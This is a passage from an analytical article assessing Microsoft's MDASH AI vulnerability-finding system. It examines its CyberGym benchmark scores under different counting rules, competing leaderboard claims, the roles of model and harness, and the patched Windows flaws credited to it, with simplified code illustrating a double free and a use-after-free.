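The any-crash score counts a task if the system triggers any crash, even one not caused by the described flaw. The target score counts a task only if at least one submitted input triggers the described flaw. The final-submission score, which CyberGym introduced in July, requires the system to choose a single input that triggers that flaw.

Suppose an agent working on the playlist task submits only a file with a long album name. It succeeds under the any-crash rule and fails under the other two. If it also submits a file with a long title, it succeeds under the target rule as well. But if it then chooses the album file as its final submission, it still fails under the final-submission rule.

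MDASH's any-crash score counts about 84 more tasks than its target score. In these tasks, the system crashed the program, but none of its inputs triggered the flaw described.

The target score and the final-submission score differ by another 61 or so tasks. In some of them, MDASH presumably had a correct input and chose a different one. Microsoft may have filtered out others. Suleyman and Gallot wrote in their August clarification that the company takes "a conservative approach" and filters out edge cases that CyberGym's evaluator might wrongly accept as valid crashes. They didn't say how many tasks this removed or give an example. A possible example is a run that ended because the program used too much memory, if the evaluator wrongly counted that as a sanitizer report.

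MDASH is good at choosing between its own inputs if the filtering removed most of the 61, but if it removed only a few, MDASH often can't tell which of its crashes matches the description. Customers would want to know which is true, because they have no patched version to compare against when they use MDASH on current software.

The idea of counting any crash predates Microsoft's use of it. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues counted an input as a success if it reproduced the target flaw or crashed the patched program, though they reported the two results separately. In the 2026 version, they count only inputs that reproduce the target flaw.

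Other crashes arguably deserve some credit, because a company that scans its software wants to know about every serious flaw, including ones it didn't ask about. Among the inputs that agents had produced for CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found 759 that crashed the patched versions of the programs. Some of these exposed ten previously unknown flaws, which had been there for an average of 969 days.

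Only 35 of the 759 inputs (fewer than 5%) still crashed the latest versions. CyberGym uses old copies of programs, so an agent can find many flaws that developers have since fixed. Some of MDASH's 84 extra crashes may come from newly discovered flaws, but most probably come from old ones that happened to be easier to trigger.

Other developers treat such crashes as a problem to avoid. Tencent (2026) describes a set procedure that keeps its agents working on the assigned vulnerability instead of "drifting toward nearby crashes".

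### The 12-point lead over Mythos

On 27 July, Suleyman and Gallot presented a bar chart comparing MDASH's 95.95% with four rival models' scores of between 83.2% and 85.6%. They wrote that MDASH had beaten Mythos, Gemini and GPT, and that it led Mythos by 12 points. They did not say in the post how Microsoft had counted. The Decoder repeated the comparison and the 12-point lead, and other news outlets also repeated the comparison.

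On 13 August, Microsoft replaced the claim of a 12-point lead with the statement that MDASH "outperforms Mythos on the CyberGym leaderboard", and identified the 96% as an any-crash score. The chart in the post still showed 95.95% beside the rivals' lower scores.

Those scores were probably target scores, the measure the leaderboard published when Mythos Preview appeared on it with 83.1%. The model in the July chart seems to be the newer Claude Mythos 5. *Ranked First on CyberGym*, an August post by the security company TrendAI, lists that model at 83.8%, about 12 points below 95.95%.

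The size of the lead depends heavily on the rule for MDASH:

| MDASH's score | Lead over Mythos 5 (83.8%) | Lead over the best rival in the chart (85.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95.95%, any-crash | About 12 points | About 10 points |
| 90.4%, target | 6.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 86.3%, final-submission | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |

If the rivals' scores are target scores, the middle row is the fair comparison, and MDASH's lead over Mythos 5 was a little more than half of what Microsoft announced. That lead was only slightly larger than the five-point lead over Mythos Preview that Microsoft reported in May. If Anthropic instead had Mythos 5 choose one input for each task, the bottom row is the fair comparison.

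Even the middle row compares a multi-model system with a single model. The leaderboard also allowed several attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A system with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have an 87.5% chance of solving it in three independent attempts, since 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A lead of a few points may therefore partly reflect how much computing each company paid for.

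### How much the small model improved the score

In its model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft says that replacing 80% of the models in MDASH with the new one improved the system's CyberGym score "from 88.4% to 95.95%". Microsoft's June result contradicts this, because MDASH had already reached 96.55% before the new model's release. For the June run, Microsoft kept the same models as in May so that it could attribute the gain to the rebuilt pipeline.

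The June and July scores both use the any-crash rule, so they are directly comparable. MDASH solved 1,455 tasks in June and 1,446 in July, a difference small enough to be chance. The new model seems to have left the score about the same, which is still a good result for such a small model. The scores are much better evidence that the new model lowers costs than that it improves accuracy.

The model card's comparison may also mix two counting rules. If the 88.45% is a target score, the matching figure for July is 90.4%, and the improvement shrinks from 7.5 points to about two, or 29 tasks. The rebuilt pipeline could account for all 29. A target score for June would show how much of the improvement came before the new model, but Microsoft has not published one.

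If the 88.45% is an any-crash score, the pipeline changes gained 122 tasks between May and June, and switching models then lost nine. Under either reading, little of the improvement came from the new model.

### MDASH's place on the leaderboard

TrendAI's August table ranks MDASH fourth with 91.0%, which doesn't match any of Microsoft's figures. That score was probably on the leaderboard briefly in early August. It can't have been there in late July, when Wiz's *Atlas* still reported first place for Wiz's own system with 90.9%.

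On 5 August, IT之家's *国际 AI 安全榜单 CyberGym 今日放榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, listed a system called DoGNAVY in third place with 90.8%. That would be consistent with MDASH in first place on 91.0% and Atlas in second on 90.9%. But on 13 August, Suleyman and Gallot gave MDASH's leaderboard score as 86.3%.

The most likely explanation is that the stricter final-submission score replaced the 91.0% between those dates, and TrendAI used an older copy of the list. TrendAI also cites a second site, BenchLM, which may have been out of date. A score of 91.0% is about 1,371 tasks, nine more than Microsoft's target score, so it may be the target score before Microsoft removed the doubtful crashes. Neither company explains the difference.

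By then, several other systems had overtaken MDASH. CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) reported a score of 91.2% for a university team in Shanghai. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, claimed first place that month, as did TrendAI (2026) on 28 August. A week later, Dream (2026), an Israeli company, claimed it too.

| Announced in 2026 | System and developer | Score | Place claimed |
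|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Atlas, Wiz | 90.9% | First |
| 5 August | DoGNAVY, DARKNAVY | 90.8% | Third |
| 8 August | Sangfor AI, Sangfor | 93.2% | First, according to TrendAI |
| Mid-August | Whitzard, Fudan University | 91.2% | Second |
| August | NSFOCUS AI, NSFOCUS | 95.02% | First |
| 28 August | AESIR, TrendAI | 97% | First |
| 4 September | Hero, Dream | 96.6% | First |

Dream described its 96.6% as the highest score recorded on CyberGym, even though TrendAI had already announced 97%. The companies may have used different rules, or Dream may have missed TrendAI's announcement. NSFOCUS describes submitting a single final input for each task, as the final-submission rule requires. TrendAI describes checking each input against both versions of the program but doesn't mention choosing a single final input.

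If these scores are comparable with MDASH's 86.3%, MDASH had fallen to eighth or lower by early September on a benchmark it led in May. Its target score of 90.4% would also put it behind all seven systems in the table, though only narrowly behind three of them.

Microsoft argues that the harness matters more than the model. TrendAI agrees, and reached 97% using seven models from four companies, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, which was not the newest model available. But IT之家 reports that DoGNAVY used a single open-source model, and NSFOCUS built its system on one model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A good harness evidently helps a great deal, but it doesn't need several models to score above 90% on this benchmark.

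### Whether the benchmark still separates good systems

In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that the best combination of agent and model reproduced 11.9% of the target flaws. By the following August, several systems scored above 90%.

depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that level 1 is now saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close together and too close to the ceiling to be informative. depthfirst, a security company, says that some apparent failures come from the benchmark. A description may not match the fix, for example, or an agent may lose a task because of a quirk in the test setup. It concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than greater skill.

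depthfirst builds its own evaluations and plans to publish more about them, so it has some interest in moving the industry on. But Microsoft's experience supports its argument. In May, some of MDASH's inputs failed because its agents had prepared them for one fuzzing tool, libFuzzer, when the task needed the format of another, honggfuzz. And of the findings that pointed to the wrong part of the code, 82% came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no function or file.

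The quality check in the CyberGym paper suggests that about 60 of the 1,507 tasks might have descriptions that people would judge inadequate, assuming the filter was right for 96% of the tasks it kept. An agent may still solve some of these, especially under the any-crash rule, but they make up 4% of the benchmark, and the top systems' scores now differ by less than that.

Chance also affects the scores. The systems that scored 90.8% and 91.2% are only about six tasks apart. If a system had an even chance of solving each of 150 borderline tasks, the number it solved would typically vary by about six from one run to the next (the standard deviation is √(150 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 6.1).

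Companies have also used the benchmark to improve the systems they test on it. Microsoft says CyberGym let it "iterate quickly" and that the results helped guide the June rebuild. The jump to 96.55% therefore partly measures how well the team fixed problems it had seen in CyberGym's tasks.

TrendAI's result came after 60 rounds of development, and its system stores inputs that worked so that it can reuse them on related tasks. The system used no language model for about 30% of the tasks it solved, relying instead on fuzzing and on altering inputs from earlier successes. Storing inputs this way would help a company that scans the same programs repeatedly, but it would be much less useful on a program the system had never seen.

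Training data could also inflate the scores, because the most recent flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025 and all the fixes are in public code. Wang and colleagues tested for this in 2025 and found no strong sign of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on flaws made public before its training data ended and 12.1% on later ones, while GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The test only works with flaws that became public after a model's training data ended, and CyberGym may have none for the models of late 2026.

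The final-submission rule made level 1 harder and left MDASH with about 206 tasks still to solve. But NSFOCUS's score of 95.02%, apparently under the same rule, suggests that this extra room for improvement is already running out.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer test by the same Berkeley group, covers more of the work, from finding a flaw to patching it. According to depthfirst, it has 920 tasks from 139 projects. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) lists it with CyberGym and ExploitGym in a public collection of security benchmarks.

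Vals AI, which tests models independently, uses vulnerabilities newer than CyberGym's. Its patching test reruns the original crashing input, then checks whether the patched program behaves like the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent hasn't seen. These unseen inputs help catch patches that block only the original crashing input.

depthfirst also wants benchmarks to measure the number of false positives for each confirmed flaw. For MDASH, that would be more useful than another point on level 1, because Microsoft's published tests on real Windows code don't provide it either.

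## What the missed cases and model swaps show

A score of 96.55% doesn't show why MDASH failed on the other 52 tasks. For its June run, Microsoft traced each failure to a stage of the pipeline:

| Stage | Tasks lost | Share of the misses | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | 15.4% | The agents did not report the described flaw |
| Validate | 10 | 19.2% | The agents rejected the described flaw as a false positive |
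| Prove | 34 | 65.4% | The agents did not produce a working input |

By this count, the prove stage failed on 34 of the 1,489 tasks that reached it, or 2.3%. The scan stage lost about 0.5% of its tasks and the validate stage 0.7%. Microsoft concludes that proving flaws is the main bottleneck, both in the benchmark and on real software.

The any-crash rule hides some failures, though, because the 52 don't include tasks in which MDASH triggered only a different flaw. There were about 84 such tasks in July and an unknown number in June. If the June number was similar, and MDASH lost the described flaw during scanning or validation in more than 50 of those tasks, then it lost more flaws in those two stages combined than in the prove stage.

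CyberGym's descriptions also make the search easier. In *AI vulnerability discovery runs inside the Windows build pipeline*, Zorz (2026) reports a test without such descriptions. The system tested was Hyenas, built by researchers from Microsoft and two American universities, whose agents, like MDASH's, audit, validate and prove. In *Microsoft's AI Hyenas Found 225 Hidden Windows Flaws*, Faisal (2026) describes MDASH as a version of Hyenas, and both systems' discoveries include the double free in IKEEXT.

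Hyenas scanned six open-source projects, and the researchers compared its reports with 294 flaws that became public after its model finished training. Hyenas found 60.7% of them. The large gap between this result and those on CyberGym suggests that agents miss many more flaws when nobody tells them what to look for, although the projects differ from CyberGym's and some of the misses may have come from the prove stage.

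### Flaws that the agents overlooked

The description of task arvo:53536 mentions a stack buffer overflow that occurs when the code finds a "tag" and doesn't check the output size. It doesn't name a file or function, and many functions in a large program might handle something called a tag. MDASH's list of code to examine left out the flawed part. Microsoft counts this as a scan failure, but the mistake happened in the prepare stage.

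In May, 82% of the findings aimed at the wrong area of code had already come from tasks with vague descriptions. Microsoft doesn't report how many tasks have vague descriptions, so their effect is unclear. A vague description would make such a mistake about 4.6 times as likely (82 ÷ 18) if half of all tasks had one, but would make no difference if 82% did.

Customers who scan their own code give MDASH no description of the flaw, so the system has to choose where to look first. In arvo:23547, it chose wrongly, giving other C code priority over the lexer/parser component that contained the flaw. A lexer/parser splits text into words and symbols and works out how they fit together. A similar mistake could easily happen on a customer's program, because a scan with a limited budget has to put some code last.

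### A real flaw rejected for its wording

The scan stage found the use-after-free flaw in arvo:3569, but its report mentioned only a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. (A destructor is a function that cleans up after an object the program no longer needs.) The validating agents looked for a way the program could free that memory, found none, and rejected the report.

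When Microsoft tried newer models on the same task, GPT-5.5 wrote a much more concrete report. It cited a call to a cleanup function on line 210 and named the pieces of memory that the function frees. The validating agents could check this claim by reading the code, instead of searching for a path that the auditor had only guessed at.

So a better scan can fix what looks like a validation failure. Microsoft also plans to refine its agents' instructions, have the agents write findings in a fixed structure, and add checks that reduce ambiguity.

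Accepting more hypothetical reports would be simpler and would probably raise the CyberGym score, which gives little credit for removing false alarms. But on ordinary code, it could be a bad change. Zorz reports that even after validation, only 22.9% of Hyenas' reports matched one of the known flaws. Some of the rest may describe real but unpublished flaws, but engineers would still have to examine them all.

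### Proofs that didn't work

Many of the 34 failures in the prove stage involved complicated file formats, such as video, fonts and PDFs. In some tasks, the agents tried fuzzing and ran out of time. In others, the program took too long to build or didn't build at all.

Some inputs crashed MDASH's own copy of a program but not the benchmark's copy, for example because the two copies had different build settings or the agent had picked the wrong program to test. In these cases, MDASH may still have analyzed the flaw correctly. A customer could have the same problem if an agent proved a flaw in a version of the program that nobody uses.

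For real software, Microsoft plans to reuse the build instructions and sample inputs that OSS-Fuzz has for many open-source projects. This should help less with private code, which OSS-Fuzz doesn't cover.

### Newer models on the 52 tasks

Microsoft then reran the 52 missed tasks with newer models. Four OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.3-codex) handled the stages up to validation, and Claude Opus 4.6 built the proofs. In two further runs, Microsoft kept the findings from that experiment and changed only the model that built the proofs:

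| Model for the prove stage | Solved, out of 52 | Projected total, out of 1,507 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 (36.5%) | 1,474 (97.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 (40.4%) | 1,476 (97.9%) |
| GPT-5.5-cyber | 23 (44.2%) | 1,478 (98.1%) |

Each projected total adds the newly solved tasks to the 1,455 solved in June, under the any-crash rule. Microsoft didn't rerun those 1,455 and assumes "no regressions" among them. If the new models failed on 19 of them (1.3%), the gain in the first row would disappear.

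Some regressions are likely, because chance affects which tasks a system solves. Suppose MDASH has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, can never solve two others, and always solves the rest. It will miss about 52 in a typical run. If Microsoft reran only those 52 with the same models, MDASH would solve about 25 of them, and the projected total would rise to about 98.2%. A full rerun would show no improvement, because MDASH would also fail about 25 tasks that it had solved before.

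The real number of borderline tasks is unknown, so this doesn't show that the newer models' gains were luck. Microsoft could have checked by running the old models on the 52 tasks again, but its post reports no such run. The line-by-line report in arvo:3569 is some evidence of a real improvement, but it is only one example.

Microsoft attributes most of the gain to more precise findings from the scan stage. The first experiment can't confirm this, because it changed the models for both finding and proving. Only 18 of the 52 tasks had originally failed before the prove stage, so at least one of the 19 solved with Opus 4.6, and at least five of the 23 solved with GPT-5.5-cyber, had failed at the prove stage. Those tasks may have needed a better prover, or a clearer report for the prover.

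The three proving models are easier to compare because they all started from the same findings. They used the same three strategies (code-based, fuzzing-based and custom instrumentation) but chose different ones for different tasks. Only GPT-5.5-cyber solved arvo:61902, using custom instrumentation. Microsoft cautions that 52 tasks are too few to show that the OpenAI models are consistently better provers, and a difference of two to four tasks could easily be chance.

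### Does the harness do the work?

In its launch post, Microsoft concludes that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". It argues that no single prompt could find flaws like the one in IKEEXT, which spans six files, and that validation separates usable findings from a backlog of suspicions. It also argues that the harness will outlast any one model.

The post explains why "single-model systems missed" two of the Windows flaws, but it describes no test of such a system on that code. It contrasts MDASH with a model that is given one function at a time. That is a weak baseline, since a single agent with a search tool can open all six files. A comparison with such an agent would better show how much MDASH adds.

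The June result is the best evidence for Microsoft's claim, because the number of missed tasks fell from 174 to 52 with the same models. However, the counting rule may also have changed. July's score supports the claim too, since it stayed almost unchanged even though a small model was by then doing all but the hardest tasks.

A more detailed account comes from depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*. The company improved its own CyberGym agent step by step and measured the success rate on 50 tasks:

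| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| The same agent with GPT-5 | 30% |
| A better explanation of the test setup | Almost 38% |
| Tools for instrumenting and rebuilding the program | 41% |
| A separate agent for instrumentation | 48% |
| Helper agents for small jobs | 51% |

Changing the model added eight points, and the other changes added 21. The separate agent helped because the original one often did not use its new tools and made quick attempts instead. Seven points on 50 tasks is only three or four tasks, but the finished system also solved about 53% of roughly 1,320 tasks outside the development set.

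Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 50% for it, nearly matching the system depthfirst had built around GPT-5. depthfirst argues that gains from better models and better systems add together, since it could put the new model into its own system. But they may add only partly. For example, if a new model already plans well enough to use the instrumentation tools, a separate agent for that job will help less.

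Written instructions can also affect results. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* describes researchers who paid once for an expensive step that produced auditing playbooks, then ran them on cheap models. Their results beat OpenAI's product, which uses its own model and software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the playbooks.

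The model swaps count against the stronger version of Microsoft's claim. If the projections are right, newer models eliminated 37% to 44% of the remaining misses with no change to the pipeline. The June rebuild eliminated 70% of May's misses, or a smaller share if the counting rule changed. The harness may still have contributed more than the model, but the model clearly contributed too.

Other companies' results suggest that engineering around the model helps, but they don't show that MDASH's particular design is necessary. In TrendAI's August table, the leading systems all scored above 90%, while the best single model listed, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 84.5%. TrendAI says a better model adds a few points and a better system adds 50. Its table shows a gap of only about 12 points between its own system and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, TrendAI's system mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the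 gap between the system and that model alone would probably be wider.

The choice of model can matter much more when agents search for unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which 45 agents with identical instructions looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and another agent made the final decisions. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, more than six times the 41 that Claude Opus 4.8 found on the same task. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, about a pipeline for finding and patching flaws in the Linux kernel, also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities.

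### Comparisons of one agent with many

Several research groups have compared single agents with multi-agent systems, mostly on problems much smaller than Windows. The closest parallel to MDASH's debate is VulTrial, a mock court in which agents playing a security researcher, the code's author and a moderator argue over a suspected flaw. VulTrial improved on single agents by 102%, according to the summary in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026).

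A percentage like that can mislead when the starting point is low. *MAVUL* (2025) tested systems on pairs of functions, one flawed and one fixed, and gave credit only for judging both correctly. The paper's multi-agent system, also called MAVUL, scored 600% higher than the average single-agent method. But two of those single-agent methods got only 1.5% and 3.5% of the pairs right. If those two were typical, MAVUL judged about 17.5% of the pairs correctly.

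Debate between agents doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. *VulAgent* (2025) reports false positive rates above 90% on one dataset for methods including VulTrial. VulAgent treats each suspected flaw as a hypothesis and checks it in a separate step, which left people fewer false alarms to review. For MDASH, this suggests that the quality of the checking matters more than the number of debating agents.

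Specialisation gave a clearer benefit in *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026), a test on 31 known flaws in Rust programs. Four agents with different jobs detected flaws in 26 files (83.9%), compared with 16 (51.6%) for a single agent. The four agents also produced test code that compiled for 28 files, compared with 18 for the single agent, so much of the gain may have come from getting the code to compile. They took 6.8 minutes per file, while the single agent took 4.2 and might have done better with the extra time.

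How agents work together can matter more than how many there are. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) compared five arrangements over 120 runs each. Agents working independently found and confirmed the flaw in 64.2% of runs, a single agent in 50.8%, and a group under a central coordinator in 36.7%. The single agent was much cheaper and faster than any of the groups.

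This result supports MDASH's use of auditors that work independently. In 49 of the same study's runs, the agents identified the right kind of flaw but couldn't confirm it by running the program. All 49 involved compiled programs rather than websites, which is consistent with the trouble MDASH has in its prove stage.

Agents that never communicate can't build on each other's discoveries. But agents agree too easily and can repeat one mistake at scale, according to PentesterLab (2026), a security training company. It also reports that coordinated and independent agents in Anthropic's study found surprisingly few of the same flaws. So a company with enough money might run both kinds of search.

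### How to separate the effects

The usual way to measure what a part contributes is an ablation, which removes that part and repeats the test. Microsoft's launch and June posts report no ablation of the debate, the specialist auditors or any other single stage. The June rebuild changed several things at once, so even with the models held constant, its result can't show which change helped.

A better experiment would vary the model and the harness separately. These invented scores show why all four combinations are necessary:

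| | One agent with tools | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 88% |
| Newer model | 80% | 95% |

Here the harness adds 38 points to the older model and 15 to the newer one. It would be fair to credit the harness for the older model's result, but that would poorly predict the newer model's result. Further runs could then remove the debate, replace the specialists with copies of the general auditor, or use the same model for both sides of the debate.

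Each version should have the same token budget, because otherwise what looks like the benefit of good design may partly come from extra computing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. If MDASH uses five times as many, it should be compared with a single agent that can make five attempts.

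The single agent also needs the same information and tools. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a system that blocks unauthorised requests to web applications, made this comparison by merging two agents into one equally informed agent. The results were identical, but fixed rules had settled every request before an agent had to judge it, so the test couldn't show whether two agents were better than one. An ablation of MDASH's debate would need enough doubtful findings to avoid the same problem.

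The test would also need code without the flaw. CyberGym has a patched version of every program, so Microsoft could run MDASH on both versions and count how often it still reported the flaw in the patched one. The debate would be worth keeping if removing it recovered the ten flaws that validation rejected but added hundreds of false reports on patched code.

Researchers have begun running similar tests on Windows itself. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) uses twelve targets from a single Windows 11 build and examines the effects of the model, the budget and the analysis tools separately. Its agents have no internet access, so they can't look up a known flaw or its fix. The targets are compiled programs, which MDASH can't yet index, but Microsoft could apply the same design to its own source code.

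## Flaws found in shipped Windows code

By mid-June 2026, Microsoft had credited MDASH with finding 26 previously unknown flaws in Windows and had patched all of them. These discoveries are a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score, because nobody could have tuned the system to find these particular flaws and no model's training data could have described them.

### The May and June lists

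Microsoft's launch post lists 16 of the flaws, and Microsoft's June post adds ten. Grouped by component, they are:

| Component | Its job | May | June | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tcpip.sys` | Internet traffic | 10 | 0 | Denial of service (4), remote code execution (2), security feature bypass (2), information disclosure (1), elevation of privilege (1) |
| IKEEXT | Keys for encrypted connections | 2 | 0 | Remote code execution (1), denial of service (1) |
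| `http.sys` | Web requests | 1 | 1 | Denial of service (May), remote code execution (June) |
| DNS client | Looking up internet addresses | 1 | 1 | Remote code execution (May), elevation of privilege (June) |
| Netlogon | Logging in to a company network | 1 | 0 | Remote code execution |
| Telnet client | An old way to control another computer | 1 | 0 | Information disclosure |
| Hyper-V | Running virtual machines | 0 | 3 | Remote code execution (3) |
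| DHCP client | Obtaining a network address | 0 | 2 | Information disclosure (2) |
| Active Directory Domain Services | Accounts on a company network | 0 | 1 | Remote code execution |
| Remote Desktop client | Working on a distant computer | 0 | 1 | Remote code execution |
| Windows kernel | The core of the system | 0 | 1 | Remote code execution |

Twelve of the 26 flaws could let an attacker run code remotely. Microsoft rated four of the May flaws critical, one each in `tcpip.sys`, IKEEXT, Netlogon and the DNS client. It rated the other 12 May flaws "important", one level down.

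Of the 16 May flaws MDASH found, 14 are familiar kinds of memory error that people had overlooked, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) similarly reports that AI models are finding more flaws in code the company had already studied closely, and that most are of well-understood kinds.

In June, Microsoft also published scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. A use-after-free in the Windows kernel and an integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space reserved for it) in `http.sys` both scored 9.8. That score normally means that an attacker could do serious damage over a network without an account or any help from a user. An otherwise identical flaw scores 8.8 if the attack needs either an account or a user's help, as the Active Directory and Remote Desktop flaws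 did. The lowest of the ten scored 5.5.

These scores describe how bad an attack could be, not how likely it is. For example, *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (Kapko, 2026) reports that attackers were already using two of the flaws fixed in September, both of which scored only 7.8.

The 26 flaws are probably not typical of Windows flaws. The May list comes from networking and authentication code because Microsoft used the system there. Only two of the 26 are elevation-of-privilege flaws, while Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 535 such flaws among the 1,093 fixed in November, or almost half. Microsoft may also have chosen to announce its most serious findings.

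### Two of the 16 came out in April

On 12 May, Microsoft wrote that "today's Patch Tuesday" included all 16 CVEs, but later in the same post it said that April's release had fixed the two flaws it describes in detail. Therefore, at most 14 of the 16 CVEs, and at most two of the four critical ones, can have been new in May's release.

The total is 16 either way, but the dates affect MDASH's share of a given month's fixes. News outlets have repeated the simpler version. For example, The Next Web's *Microsoft’s record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs* credits MDASH with finding 16 of May's flaws "by itself". Microsoft wrote only that the system "helped researchers find" them.

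### The double free, CVE-2026-33824

The IKEEXT flaw comes from an incomplete copy. Suppose a program keeps a record for each network connection, and the record contains the address of a separate block of memory that holds a name:

```c
struct record { char *name; /* other fields */ };

struct record second = first;      /* copies the address, not the block */
second.name = strdup(first.name);  /* gives the second record its own block */
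```

The code in IKEEXT made the copy but lacked the last step, so two records shared one block and the service freed it twice.

Microsoft traces the flaw through six files. One contains the incomplete copy, and the sharing begins in another. Two more contain the calls that free the block, and the last two contain the code that fills it and the code that reads it after the first call has freed it. An auditor has to follow the address through several of these files to confirm that two records share it.

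The best clue was the correct copy of the code, which was in one of the same six files. An auditor who compares the two copies can see that the flawed one lacks a step. Microsoft argues that no analysis of a single file could reveal the flaw.

However, a difference between two pieces of code may be deliberate. The second record might use the block but never free it, which would make sharing the address harmless. The debate stage tests explanations like this one.

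### The early release, CVE-2026-33827

The `tcpip.sys` flaw involves reference counting, a common way to decide when to free memory that several parts of a program share. The shared object stores a count of its users. Each part of the program adds one to the count when it starts using the object and subtracts one when it finishes. The program frees the object when the count reaches zero, so no part should touch the object after giving up its own reference. This simplified code breaks that rule:

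```c
path = find_path(packet);  /* count goes up by one */
release(path);             /* count goes down by one */
/* ... several checks ... */
use(path);                 /* the object may no longer exist */
```

In Windows, the object holds information about a network route, and a shared cache may hold another reference to it. The last line works as long as that other reference exists, which may be why testing didn't expose the flaw. But three other routines can remove the object from the cache while this function runs, and no lock makes them wait. If one of them removes it after the release, the function uses freed memory.

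Microsoft explains that a model may treat the release and the later use as unrelated, even though they are in the same function, because a branch, several checks and several early exits separate them. The auditor also has to know about the three other routines elsewhere in the code. As with IKEEXT, there was a correct version to compare. In other places, the code takes everything it needs from the object before releasing it.

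Two more of the May flaws in `tcpip.sys` involve reference-counting mistakes. One specialist agent may have found all three. That would be a success for specialisation, but it would make the flaws weaker evidence that MDASH can find many kinds of mistake.

A single model can find flaws like these two, at least when a person has already selected the code for it to read, although Microsoft presents both as ones that single-model systems missed. The Linux flaw that Heelan found with OpenAI's o3 was also a use-after-free that depended on two threads running at once.

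Microsoft's own engineers found these flaws, explained them and rated their severity. Outsiders can check the explanations by comparing the Windows files before and after the patch, as STAR Labs did for a flaw in the log-file driver.

### Credited flaws since June

The number of fixes released each Patch Tuesday has grown much faster than the number of flaws credited to MDASH. The Next Web counts 79 fixes in March, 206 in June and 622 in July. The number then reached 974 in September and 1,413 in October, and fell to 1,093 in November. Rapid7 (2026) counts 200 fixes for June, so the ten flaws credited to MDASH make up about 5% of that month's release.

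Microsoft attributes much of the growth to AI, but since June it seems to have stopped listing the flaws MDASH found each month. In May, Microsoft's response center wrote that the company had found a greater share of the month's flaws itself than in earlier months. It named the new harness as one source among several, gave no breakdown, and wrote that the longer-term rise in reports was not due to "any one model or any one change". It also said it had not changed its criteria for which flaws need a fix, so looser criteria don't explain the larger releases, at least through May.

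Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever*, wrote that a different system, Anthropic's Mythos, seemed to have been heavily involved in July's fixes. But the same flaw could count for both systems, because MDASH may use Mythos. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published five days before those fixes were released, says that MDASH uses leading vulnerability-discovery models from other companies.

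Two larger totals appeared later in the year. In October, ADSLZone's *Microsoft ya usa la inteligencia artificial para proteger Windows* (2026), a Spanish news article, reported 140 Windows flaws that Microsoft had found with help from AI. Faisal reports 225 Windows CVEs (13 critical, 154 high and 58 medium) for Hyenas, the closely related research system.

The 225 include both of the flaws described above, so adding the totals would count those flaws twice. The figure is probably the best guide to how many Windows flaws this approach has found, though versions of Hyenas other than MDASH may have found some of them. Of the 225, 6% are critical, compared with a quarter of the May list. The two counts may use different rating scales, but the gap supports the suspicion that Microsoft chose its more serious findings for the launch.

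Even 225 flaws is a small number compared with recent releases. Kapko counts 723 Windows flaws in September's release, and Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's November 2026 security update fixes 726 vulnerabilities on Windows*, counts 726 in November's. If all 225 had been fixed in those two releases, they would make up about 16% of the Windows fixes. The real share must be lower, because Microsoft had fixed some of them by April. Either MDASH has found many more flaws than Microsoft has credited to it, or most of the increase came from other tools and other people.

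Some security researchers doubt that the extra fixes matter much. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Kapko that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative said he had not seen a matching rise in attacks "yet".

Narang's advice helps a company decide what to patch first, but it is weaker as a criticism of MDASH. If customers install Microsoft's patch before anyone exploits a flaw, the flaw never appears in attack statistics, however dangerous it was. Those statistics also aren't evidence that MDASH prevented any attacks, since nobody knows whether an attacker would have found these flaws.

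### How the Windows team uses MDASH

By mid-June, according to Microsoft, the code its engineers were scanning included the Windows kernel, Hyper-V, Azure's core infrastructure and Active Directory.

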